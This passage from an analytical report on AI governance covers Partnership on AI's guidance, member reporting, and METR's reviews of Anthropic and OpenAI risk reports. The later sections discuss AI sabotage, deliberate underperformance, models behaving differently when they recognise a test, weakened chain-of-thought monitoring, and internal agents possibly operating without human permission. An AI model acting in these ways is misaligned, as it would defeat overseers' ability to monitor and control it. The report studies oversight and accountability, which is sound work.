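Many commenters argued that safety depends on more than the company that trains a model. Someone else may modify it, host it online or build an app with it, and the original developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. In July 2024 the Partnership published advice on dividing responsibility among these groups for openly released models. That November it added checklists for three common situations, including one for frontier models that a company builds into its own products without releasing them separately (Partnership on AI, *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, 2024). The consultation therefore visibly changed the text, mostly by adding advice for more kinds of organisation rather than making the original recommendations stricter.

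In its 2023 guidance, the Partnership also promised a group that would study how the recommendations worked in practice and share case examples or analysis every year "via a public reporting process". This could have shown which companies followed which guidelines. The guidance's website, last updated in July 2024, still describes the group as a future step. In 2025 the Partnership published a progress report on how developers document the effects of their models after release, but this covers only part of what the guidance asked developers to do.

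### Other publications

One of the Partnership's first major reports, in 2019, examined software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a hearing. It opposed using these tools to decide whom to detain, and set out ten requirements for any court system that used them anyway. This was an unusually firm position for a body with so many different members. The technology companies on the board were not the main sellers of the software, which probably helped.

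Another early project, ABOUT ML, developed ways for companies to document how they build and test machine learning systems, so that others can understand a system's limits. In November 2020 the Partnership launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Unlike most of the Partnership's output, it records what went wrong whether or not the company responsible wants the publicity. An independent nonprofit took over the database in 2022. The Partnership has also published guidelines on AI's effects on workers, on the treatment of data labellers and on synthetic media.

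In 2025 the Partnership turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and published three reports on their abilities and risks and on how governments might regulate them. It also held discussions in Paris and New York on assurance, meaning the methods and organisations used to check whether an AI system deserves trust. It published other reports on how companies could tell investors about the risks of their AI, and on why accounts of AI systems should include the people who work on them.

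The Partnership has also paid more attention to companies that buy AI. It launched a programme for them in April 2025, and in February 2026 it held a forum on the subject with JPMorganChase at the bank's New York headquarters. The bank's speakers included Terah Lyons, the Partnership's first director, who now runs AI policy at the bank, according to the Partnership on AI (2026). Mastercard, Capital One and IKEA's largest retailer are partners too. These companies could put pressure on AI developers that civil society groups cannot, because they can refuse to buy a product. Miles Brundage hoped that business customers would demand audits for the same reason. But so far the Partnership has mainly advised them on using AI responsibly in their own businesses.

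In October 2026 the Partnership on AI began work on AI and psychological well-being and announced eight new partners in that field, according to its list of recent posts. By then OpenAI, also a partner, had been consulting its own council on the subject for a year.

### The Global AI Progress Hub

In July 2026, at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva, the Partnership announced two projects to track what organisations do. The first is the Global AI Progress Hub, an online record in which organisations will describe the steps they have taken, their progress and the results. It is due to open to the public in spring 2027. The second is an annual report, "Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress", which will use these records to assess the whole field. Finlay said that the field had enough principles but lacked proof, according to the Partnership on AI (2026).

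This would partly fulfil the Partnership's 2023 promise of public reporting. It would also give outsiders a dated account of what a company said it was doing, which they rarely have and could later compare with its conduct. The Partnership named two early contributors, the BBC content studio BBC StoryWorks and a series on AI policy from the think tank New America. Neither develops frontier models, so they are a poor guide to how much OpenAI or Google will disclose.

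The Partnership calls the annual report independent, and people from several sectors will guide its methods. But the Partnership runs both projects, some of its partners are helping to pay for them, and the organisations in the Hub will describe their own work. A company that has made no progress can submit nothing. The headline figure for Meta's compliance with its Oversight Board's advice was far higher than published evidence could confirm. The Hub could have a similar gap between reported and confirmed progress if it accepts organisations' descriptions without asking for evidence, and the July announcement did not explain how anyone would check them.

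## Whether Partnership on AI members changed their practice

The Partnership had asked companies to report on themselves before it announced the Progress Hub. In February 2023 it published recommendations on synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video generated or altered with AI. Organisations that signed up had to report how they used the recommendations, so their reports are a good place to look for changes in practice.

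### The synthetic media framework

*PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), usually called the Framework, contains 20 practices. Some are for companies that build AI tools, some for people who create content with them, and some for platforms and publishers that distribute it. The main theme is disclosure, either direct, such as a caption viewers can read, or indirect, such as a hidden signal in the file that software can detect. Under the Framework, toolmakers should build in these signals, creators should disclose synthetic elements that change how an audience understands the content, and platforms should label synthetic content they confidently detect.

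Ten organisations backed the Framework at its launch, including OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe, the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later, according to Meedan, a nonprofit that also signed. Supporters agreed to take part in the Partnership's discussions and to contribute a case example or analysis every year. The Partnership said it would not audit or certify anyone. A company could therefore meet both requirements without labelling anything.

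The Partnership published 11 reports in early 2024, one from each of the ten founding supporters and one it wrote itself. Five more followed that November, from Meta, Microsoft, Thorn, Truepic and researchers at Stanford (Partnership on AI, 2024). By June 2025, 18 organisations had submitted reports. The reporting rule clearly worked better than an invitation would have, but the yearly requirement seems to have lapsed. None of the November reports came from a founding supporter, although almost 21 months had passed since the launch. A second report from each company could have shown whether its practice had changed since the first.

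In *From Principles to Practices* (2024), Leibowicz and Cardona, two members of the Partnership's staff, admitted that they could make organisations report but could not make them follow the guidelines. They pressed for more detail when a draft was vague, but they let each organisation choose its own subject, so companies could choose one that made them look good.

#### OpenAI's image detector

OpenAI wrote about its attempts to identify pictures made with DALL·E, its image generator. It began discussing the problem seriously in early 2023, around when the Framework appeared. One option was to record an image's origin in its metadata, the information attached to the file, but anyone can remove that by taking a screenshot. OpenAI thought a determined person could defeat a watermark fairly easily too. It chose to build a classifier, a program that judges whether a picture came from DALL·E.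 In early internal tests, it was more than 99 percent accurate on unaltered images and more than 95 percent after common changes such as cropping.

The title of Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024) is misleading. The report describes a classifier that would let OpenAI, and anyone it chose, check an image after it was made. The classifier added no disclosure to the images themselves, so ordinary viewers would learn nothing from it. OpenAI had not yet given outsiders access when it wrote the report.

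Several of the reasons OpenAI gave for the work had little to do with the Partnership. It wanted to reduce harm from misleading or abusive images and to at least match its competitors' commitments. It had also promised the White House in July 2023 that it would develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated images and sound. OpenAI found no guidance in the Framework on its hardest questions, such as who should be able to use the classifier. The clearest benefit it named came from writing the report, which it called a "helpful post-mortem exercise" on its own decisions.

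According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*, the company began adding C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images in 2024. C2PA is an open standard for recording where media came from, and the Framework had named it as an example of good practice. TikTok and the dating app Bumble had also used their reports to ask toolmakers for such signals, because a platform can label a picture more easily if the file is already marked as synthetic. A forum is a sensible place to make these requests, and they may have had some influence on OpenAI. But Adobe was already using the standard, and OpenAI had its promise to the White House to keep, so it might well have adopted C2PA anyway.

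#### The BBC, the CBC and altered faces

In Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024), the BBC described using AI to replace interviewees' faces in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous to keep them anonymous. The narrator explained the technique at the start, and a caption appeared whenever an altered face was on screen. The BBC called this "a meaningful implementation of the Framework".

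The documentary aired on 7 December 2022, nearly twelve weeks before the Partnership published the Framework. That day the trade magazine Broadcast quoted the BBC's commissioning editor, Daisy Scalchi, on how carefully her team had signposted altered faces. BBC staff might have seen a draft of the Framework, but the BBC wrote that the principles matched its existing editorial policy and instincts, so it was describing an earlier decision in the Framework's terms. The Framework may have mattered more afterwards, because the BBC found it a "valuable reference point" for internal discussions and hoped to give its staff clear guidance on synthetic media.

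Producers at the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, wanted to use a similar technique to give a victim of romance fraud a computer-generated face and voice. The CBC's standards office refused, partly because it did not know what the software company would do with the original footage, and partly because a false face might mislead viewers even with a label. The CBC wrote in Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024) that its own journalistic standards already contained every principle it had applied, and were stricter than the Framework. The two broadcasters reached opposite decisions on altered faces and both reported them as examples of the Framework in use, and the Framework probably caused neither decision.

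#### TikTok's labels

The evidence that TikTok changed its practice is stronger, because it introduced new rules after committing to the Framework in February 2023. On 21 March it announced that users would have to disclose realistic AI-generated content. Its previous policy on deepfakes was a single line, according to gHacks' *TikTok says no more to deepfake content*. In September TikTok added a tool that let creators label their own posts and began testing automatic labels. Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* credits the Framework with giving TikTok examples of harmful uses and says TikTok responded to its advice on disclosure.

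However, TikTok announced the rule only 22 days after the Partnership published the Framework. A company with more than a billion users probably needs longer than that to write a new global policy, so TikTok had most likely begun before it signed, perhaps working from a draft of the Framework. *Helping creators understand our rules with refreshed Community Guidelines* (de Bailliencourt, 2023), which announced the policy, mentioned that TikTok had consulted more than 100 organisations but did not name the Partnership. In September, *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content* (TikTok, 2023) mentioned the company's commitment to the Framework, but credited David Rand, a researcher at MIT, with helping to guide the design of the labels.

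TikTok also badly needed to look responsible that March. The American government had demanded that TikTok's Chinese owner sell its stake or face a national ban, and TikTok's chief executive was due to appear before Congress two days after the announcement, according to PetaPixel's *TikTok’s New Guidelines Say AI-Generated Media Must be Disclosed* (2023). The Framework most likely helped TikTok with the details of a rule it was going to write anyway. That would be useful help, but far too little for the Partnership to claim the rule as its own achievement.

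#### What the Partnership learned

Members also influenced the Partnership, and this influence is easier to trace. Leibowicz and Cardona listed changes to the Framework that the first reports had suggested, such as advice on using the likeness of someone who has died or gone missing. WITNESS had raised that problem, and the video company D-ID had faced it when recreating victims of domestic violence with their families' consent.

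After all 18 organisations had reported, Leibowicz and Cardona (2025), in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, based new recommendations on what they called a "limited sample". They suggested that organisations publish regular compliance reports and consider outside verification for high-stakes uses, neither of which the Partnership had asked of its signatories in 2023.

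### DeepMind's rules for data workers

DeepMind made the most specific changes that anyone has traced to the Partnership's guidance. AI developers pay large numbers of people, often through online platforms, to label images, correct transcripts and rate model outputs. Clients on these platforms can reject a whole batch of finished tasks, which often leaves the workers unpaid and lowers their ratings. In 2021 the Partnership published a white paper on how developers could treat these workers better, and DeepMind agreed to follow its recommendations.

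DeepMind already had an ethics committee for research on human behaviour, chaired by someone from outside the company. The committee followed rules written for research participants, who must be free to leave a study and whose payment cannot depend on completing a task successfully. These rules fitted data workers badly, since they earn money by completing tasks, so research teams had to find good practice for themselves. *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal 2022), the Partnership's study of the project, reports that DeepMind had recognised this problem before it turned to the Partnership's white paper.

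Staff from both organisations first examined how DeepMind's teams commissioned this work. They drafted new documents, showed them to researchers, engineers and lawyers, and tested them with two research teams. After further revisions, DeepMind introduced the documents across the company. Researchers received two pages of guidelines, a checklist for writing clear instructions, a table comparing the firms and platforms that supply workers, and a spreadsheet of living wages where many workers live.

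The guidelines covered five steps, which Paterson and Hawkins (2022), in *Best practices for data enrichment*, set out for DeepMind:

1. Choose a suitable payment method and pay every worker above the local living wage.
2. Run a pilot before the full project.
3. Find workers who suit the task.
4. Give them instructions or training materials that someone has checked.
5. Set up clear and regular ways to communicate with them.

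DeepMind also adopted firmer rules, described in Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*. It banned mass rejections without a reason and promised to pay workers for their time unless there was clear evidence of fraud. It would also use suppliers only in regions where workers receive cash, not gift cards or vouchers.

DeepMind kept its existing ethics review process and added a first stage to separate research participants from paid workers. The ban on mass rejections looks like a real change, because managers could previously use them to save money.

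DeepMind would probably have written some rules without the Partnership. Its use of data workers was growing, and it expected central guidance to save researchers' time and improve the quality of its data. The white paper gave it a ready-made set of standards, which may have been more generous to workers than any DeepMind would have written alone. For example, the Partnership had already recommended paying a living wage, which a company that mainly wanted faster approvals could have left out.

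The evidence is weaker on how the changes affected workers. Paterson and Hawkins wrote that the changes had "enhanced the experience of the people involved", but they reported no data on wages or rejection rates and no comments from workers. The early feedback in Partnership on AI's *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps* came from DeepMind's research teams, who liked having clear guidelines and found the process efficient. DeepMind and the Partnership also shared an interest in presenting the project as a success, since DeepMind helps govern the Partnership.

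#### Whether other companies followed

Jindal called DeepMind the first company to work with the Partnership in this way. The Partnership put versions of the documents online for others to use, and its 2023 guidance on foundation models repeated the advice on a living wage. However, these publications are not evidence that any worker received a raise.

Conditions across the industry remain poor. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a series of reports from the German development agency GIZ, describes precarious work among data workers and content moderators, with a focus on the Global South. The Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity studied data workers in the United States and called the global supply chain "highly opaque". A few companies could still treat their workers well in an industry that generally treats them badly. To find out which partners do,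 an outsider would need their contracts with labelling firms or, better, the workers' payslips.

### The trouble with tracing ABOUT ML

The influence of ABOUT ML, the Partnership's project on documenting machine learning systems, is hard to trace. AI companies now commonly publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it performs badly. This is much the kind of openness ABOUT ML promoted, but researchers at Google had proposed model cards in 2018, before the project began, and ABOUT ML drew on their idea and others like it.

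A model card is therefore poor evidence that its publisher followed the Partnership. Stronger evidence would be a company policy, law or technical standard that cited ABOUT ML or copied wording found only there. TikTok provided this kind of evidence when it named the Framework in its announcement about labels.

### Members who left

The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. When it announced in *Artificial intelligence* that it had joined, it called ethical principles only a first step and said it looked forward to working on ways to enforce accountability. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

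Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Its members held radically different views, and Access Now concluded that the Partnership's work could never match its own position.

Access Now was bound to be disappointed about a ban on facial recognition, since Amazon and Microsoft were partners and sold the technology. Its complaint about consultation is more damaging, because a multi-stakeholder forum should at least get companies to listen to civil society. Still, one year is a short time to judge by, and another member might have had a better experience.

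Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) reports that she saw early signs of progress in "incremental choices" by corporate members. For example, Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection competition that the Partnership oversaw, though joining a competition doesn't commit a company to change its products. Lyons also believed that the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but she declined to name the companies, so outsiders could not check her best evidence.

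That June, during mass protests over racial justice in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft had temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to the police, a larger concession than anything Lyons cited. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all partners at the time, had campaigned for or supported legal bans on the technology. They did this outside the Partnership, which suggests that they did not expect the Partnership to resolve the issue.

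VentureBeat also noted that the Partnership rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers. It later named the working group behind its 2023 guidance on foundation models. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, another partner in 2020, are missing from the list of partners in its 2025 annual report. The list doesn't include reasons, and groups may leave because they lack staff or money. Other critics of the technology industry have stayed, including the ACLU and the free expression group Article 19.

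Baidu's departure in June 2020 is much weaker evidence about the Partnership's influence. The Chinese search company blamed the cost of membership and its own finances, and Lyons said it hoped to return in 2021, according to Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020). *Baidu leaves Partnership on AI* cites Wired's estimate that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars. A fee of $300,000 would have been about 0.002 percent of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion, so money can hardly have been the only reason. Experts pointed to rising tension between China and the United States.

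Baidu was the Partnership's only Chinese member, and by the end of 2025 no other Chinese AI developer had replaced it on the partner list. The Partnership may well influence Chinese developers through published guidance, but it cannot require them to report, which it did require of the Framework's signatories.

### Whether voluntary guidance holds off regulation

Rodrigo Ochigame, a former MIT researcher who had worked with the Partnership, saw talk of "ethical AI" as part of an effort to avoid enforceable law. If he is right, even real improvements at member companies could do more harm than good, because they would help prevent rules that bound everyone.

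In 2024, Leibowicz and Cardona conceded it was "often true" that technology companies promote voluntary governance to hold off regulation. But they argued that organisations wanted guidance when no law on synthetic media could keep up with the technology, and that practices companies had already tried could help legislators write better rules. They also argued that compulsory reports would help civil society hold companies to account.

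Europe has since gone beyond voluntary promises. OpenAI now supports the European Commission's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which helps to implement the EU's AI Act. The Framework did not stop Europe from legislating, but it could still have helped companies argue for weaker rules elsewhere. Researchers could check this by looking for mentions of the Framework in companies' lobbying against labelling laws. The European rules also make the Framework's later influence harder to detect, since a signatory that labels its images may just be preparing to obey the law.

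### The missing proof

The evidence that members changed their practice comes almost entirely from the members themselves and the Partnership's staff. In the Partnership's annual report for 2025, its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, wrote that "our collective impact is clear". The report lists publications, meetings and new partners but gives no measured change at any member company. When the Partnership announced its Progress Hub in July 2026, Finlay said the field as a whole lacked proof in the form of "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice, and the Partnership itself also lacks such proof.

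Outsiders could easily check some of the Framework's practices. A researcher could download images from several generators and see which carry C2PA metadata, or post synthetic videos to several platforms and count how many receive a label. Comparing signatories with similar companies that never signed would help separate the Framework's influence from pressures on the whole industry. The comparison would need measurements from before February 2023, in case the signatories were already more careful. Researchers can no longer test the products as they were then, although old policies survive online. The Partnership could still collect a baseline for its new work on AI and psychological well-being by recording how its partners' chatbots respond to distressed users before it publishes any guidance.

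## Independent reviews of companies' safety reports

Twice in 2026, the research nonprofit METR published a pair of reviews of the same Anthropic safety report. In each pair, one review covered the text METR first received, and the other covered the text as Anthropic had revised it after reading METR's objections, or as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. Readers can compare the two to see what the criticism changed, which was never possible with the reports by Partnership on AI members.

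### Testing a model and reviewing an argument

Outside testers set a model tasks and measure how well it does. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is best known for such tests. It estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Testers need access to the model itself, preferably before release and without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal can hide what the model is able to do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving testers early versions of GPT-5, some with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to check whether it was doing badly on purpose.

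A reviewer starts from the company's report and asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The reviewer may never run the model, but needs the unredacted report, the internal documents behind it and employees who will answer questions. In early 2026, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about a single report. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks.

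In that review and its later ones, METR graded each important claim on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the company's reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim. METR calls an objection critical only if the problem is likely to affect the report's main conclusion. Because the grades are separate, METR can agree with a company's conclusion and still reject the argument for it.

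Neither testing a model nor reviewing a company's documents can replace the other. Testers can't tell from a model that the company has misread a survey of its own staff, and reviewers who only read documents have to trust the company's description of its tests. Both groups also need to be free to publish, or only the company learns from their work.

Donors helped METR hire more researchers in 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Donor funding should make it easier for METR to criticise a company than if it depended on that company's fees. But METR still needs companies to share their models and documents, and its reviews don't describe any law that requires them to.

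### Anthropic's case on automated research

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, a document in which a company argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. One section covered AI that could automate research and development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if AI did the work of large research teams, progress in weapons development, robotics or AI itself might become fast enough to threaten international security. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such a catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and for any weaker model.

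METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how Anthropic reached this conclusion. Its models did so well on most of its autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none thought so. It reasoned that if the model could not do a junior researcher's job, it could not automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early sign of what AI could do in other fields, so it considered the risk low in those fields too.

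#### METR's objections

The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 percent, the survey would have produced the same unanimous result as if they had all thought it was zero. Anthropic needed to show that the chance was very low, but the question could only show that employees thought it was below 50 percent.

The answers were not unanimous at first. Three employees had said that replacing a junior researcher was likely within three months, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up with the people who gave reassuring answers. METR read summaries of the conversations and saw no reason to suspect strong pressure, but pointed out that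 an employee may find it harder to give an alarming answer to a colleague than on a form. It also disliked the survey's wording, which labelled the most important table as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see".

METR considered the follow-up, the wording and the small sample minor problems. It was more worried about whether employees could answer the question at all. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately, especially for a model they have barely used.

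Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic had not explained why AI would be able to automate AI research before it could automate other work, such as dangerous work in biology. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an argument for it. AI could also speed up research dangerously without replacing people entirely. METR gave the example of a company where AI runs and analyses all the experiments, while people only choose the research direction.

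METR therefore judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Without this outside evidence, METR would likely have disagreed with Anthropic.

The review is therefore more reassuring about Opus 4.6 than about how Anthropic assesses its models. In February, Anthropic could not have known how months of public use would turn out. By the time METR finished its review in late April, Anthropic also had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

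#### What Anthropic agreed to correct

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. The original version, which METR recommends reading, assesses the report as it stood then. The updated version accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. The two versions differ by only two objections.

The more serious objection was that Anthropic had miscounted. One of the five employees it contacted had never directly answered the question about replacing a junior researcher. Anthropic decided this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. So 15 employees had put the chance below 50 percent, and one had given no usable answer. METR learned this from private correspondence, so a critic with only the public report could not have caught the mistake.

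The other correction concerned the word "modest". The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but Anthropic left the word out when it described the result, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

Both corrections matter to anyone who relies on the report, but they did little to strengthen its argument. METR did not expect Anthropic to repeat the survey with a better question or to explain why AI research was a good early sign. METR reached the same overall verdict in both versions.

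### Two earlier reviews of Anthropic

METR had already reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions an AI system takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Both times it withdrew more objections than it did in May.

| Subject of the report | What happened to METR's objections | METR's view of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 | Agreed, and found the evidence strong enough |
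| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | METR withdrew 2 significant and 6 minor ones | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models (May 2026) | METR withdrew 1 significant and 1 minor one | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

These numbers are a rough guide at best. Some objections in the final 2025 review were new, and METR dropped or downgraded a few others because of unpublished information from Anthropic. The last column is more interesting because it reflects a change in the arguments Anthropic could make. In 2025 it could argue that Opus 4 often failed at complicated tasks, and METR largely accepted this. That kind of argument became harder to make as the models improved and the tests became too easy.

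The most valuable discovery came from the 2025 review. Anthropic's monitoring depends partly on reading a model's chain of thought. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the chain of thought may no longer reliably show what the model is doing. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic initially indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

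METR's question had led Anthropic to discover something about its own training. METR did not want to rely on the company's word for the rest of the checklist, so it asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and that person's account was consistent with the checklist. This is mildly encouraging but falls well short of an audit.

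Anthropic's team wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that it largely agreed with METR's review and an internal one, but did not endorse every concern they raised. It thought more time would have settled some disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting.

Anthropic made more changes to its argument in the second sabotage report. It had based a central claim on the idea that dangerous goals would mainly come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR objected that such goals could also come from other stages of training, and wanted Anthropic to state more clearly what abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists both among the objections METR withdrew after Anthropic's revisions. METR still doubted that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour were sensitive enough,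 since a model may act differently when it recognises a test. METR (2026) recommends the earlier of its two reviews in this case too.

Anthropic could veto publication of either of the 2026 reviews. It never did, and its only redaction led METR to reword one minor objection that revealed too much about how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it hadn't been published. This made the veto less dangerous, but METR still wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.

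### OpenAI's review of its own methods

OpenAI asked outsiders for advice at an earlier stage, before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. Anyone can download and retrain these open-weight models, so users can remove their safeguards. OpenAI therefore trained its own copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous biological and cybersecurity tasks, to find out what a malicious user might achieve.

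Few outside organisations had the equipment and expertise to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results instead. Over several weeks, it showed them records of test runs and details of the training, and collected their recommendations. It reports that their feedback changed the final training process. OpenAI's research paper and the models' system card, the safety document published with a release, list the recommendations it adopted and give its reasons for declining others.

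This is close to a duty to respond, although OpenAI took it on voluntarily and for a single project. The changes were substantive, because a weak attempt to make the models dangerous could have made them look safer than they were. The assessors advised OpenAI on how to measure the worst case, but OpenAI chose what to ask them, decided whether the result was acceptable, and went on to release the models.

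#### Pay and permission to publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, directly or with credits for using its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results, a condition Brundage and colleagues recommend.

OpenAI's control over publication is more worrying. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their work before they publish it. OpenAI says this is to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts it has published require its written approval without limiting its reasons for refusing. The excerpts also make the agreement's terms and the assessor's work for OpenAI confidential, so an assessor who thought the terms were unfair might not be free to reveal them.

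OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these excerpts, since most companies keep such contracts private. It has also approved several critical technical assessments for publication, including METR's report on GPT-5, but there is no public list of what it refused to approve.

### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had more freedom when it assessed several companies at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how their employees used AI agents and how the companies monitored those agents. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started operating on a small scale without human permission, but could not have withstood a determined effort to stop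 them.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits to improve accuracy or add information. This was a clear improvement on METR's agreements with Anthropic, because no company could suppress the overall verdict.

METR first wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which non-public information METR could publish. The company could also ask METR to make information anonymous. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that it removed some interesting supporting details without notice.

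A company could also withdraw at any point before it had approved the release of its information. It could have done so because it disliked METR's private assessment, and the public would not have learned that it had taken part. The four named companies all stayed, but outsiders cannot tell whether any others withdrew.

METR is unusually frank about what it held back. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it contested relatively few redactions. It explains that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

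Leaving out a claim that one cannot defend is ordinary care, but avoiding comparisons is harder to justify. Customers and regulators would want to know which company had the weakest monitoring, and that company would have had the most reason to improve. Still, METR might not have got access to any of the four companies if it had insisted on ranking them, so the compromise was probably worth making once. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that the pilot was not designed to hold companies robustly to account. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

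### How common outside review is

Few companies let outsiders examine their evidence this closely. Brundage and colleagues placed even METR's early work for Anthropic at the lowest of their four assurance levels.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose about their models. One indicator is whether an organisation financially independent of the developer has direct access to the training data. OpenAI disclosed nothing about this and scored zero, according to CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which draws on OpenAI's documents about its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI earned one point on the first 29 indicators, for explaining how website owners can keep its data-collecting software away. The index measures disclosure, so an outside organisation may have had access that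 OpenAI didn't mention.

Anthropic has commissioned more reviews than most companies, but not for every risk. Before it released Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, it shared a version of the model with outsiders to assess risks such as autonomous action. It disclosed no outside assessment of whether the model could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination* examines that question using only public evidence. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of the company's threshold, but found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had not asked a third party to check. They noted that only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons. They also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too little computing time on one test, but could not tell without private information.

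They contrasted this with a review by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio of a recent Anthropic risk report. SecureBio had seen the private data behind the company's decision and could ask further questions.

A review of one section can also miss a serious problem in another. METR did not review the biological and chemical weapons sections of Anthropic's February report. In those sections, Anthropic described the filters that stop its models from helping to make such weapons and listed the exempt users, who included up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. In August the company disclosed a much larger gap. The filters had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, which about 50,000 people could access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats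 with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic had redacted parts of the February section, so the private version may have mentioned the contractors. If it did not, a reviewer who checked only the logic of the argument would also have missed them. To find them, someone would have had to examine the systems or ask which users the list left out.

#### When Anthropic must ask for a review

Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if it has redacted so much of a report that readers of the public version could not judge the overall risk, and the report covers a model that Anthropic believes could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was well short of that ability, so these rules would not have required any of METR's reviews of it.

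The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have been able to request a review since April 2026, and they must approve the reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had not requested one for the August risk report, and he thinks they should next time. The August report did include a review by Claude, which may well spot a weak argument but is not independent of Anthropic, the company that trained it.

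When a review does take place, the policy gives reviewers more protection than METR had in the spring. They must keep certain information confidential but can publish anything else, including any concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic also says it will avoid organisations that depend entirely on AI companies for their success, though this could be hard in such a small field.

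### Changes beyond the text

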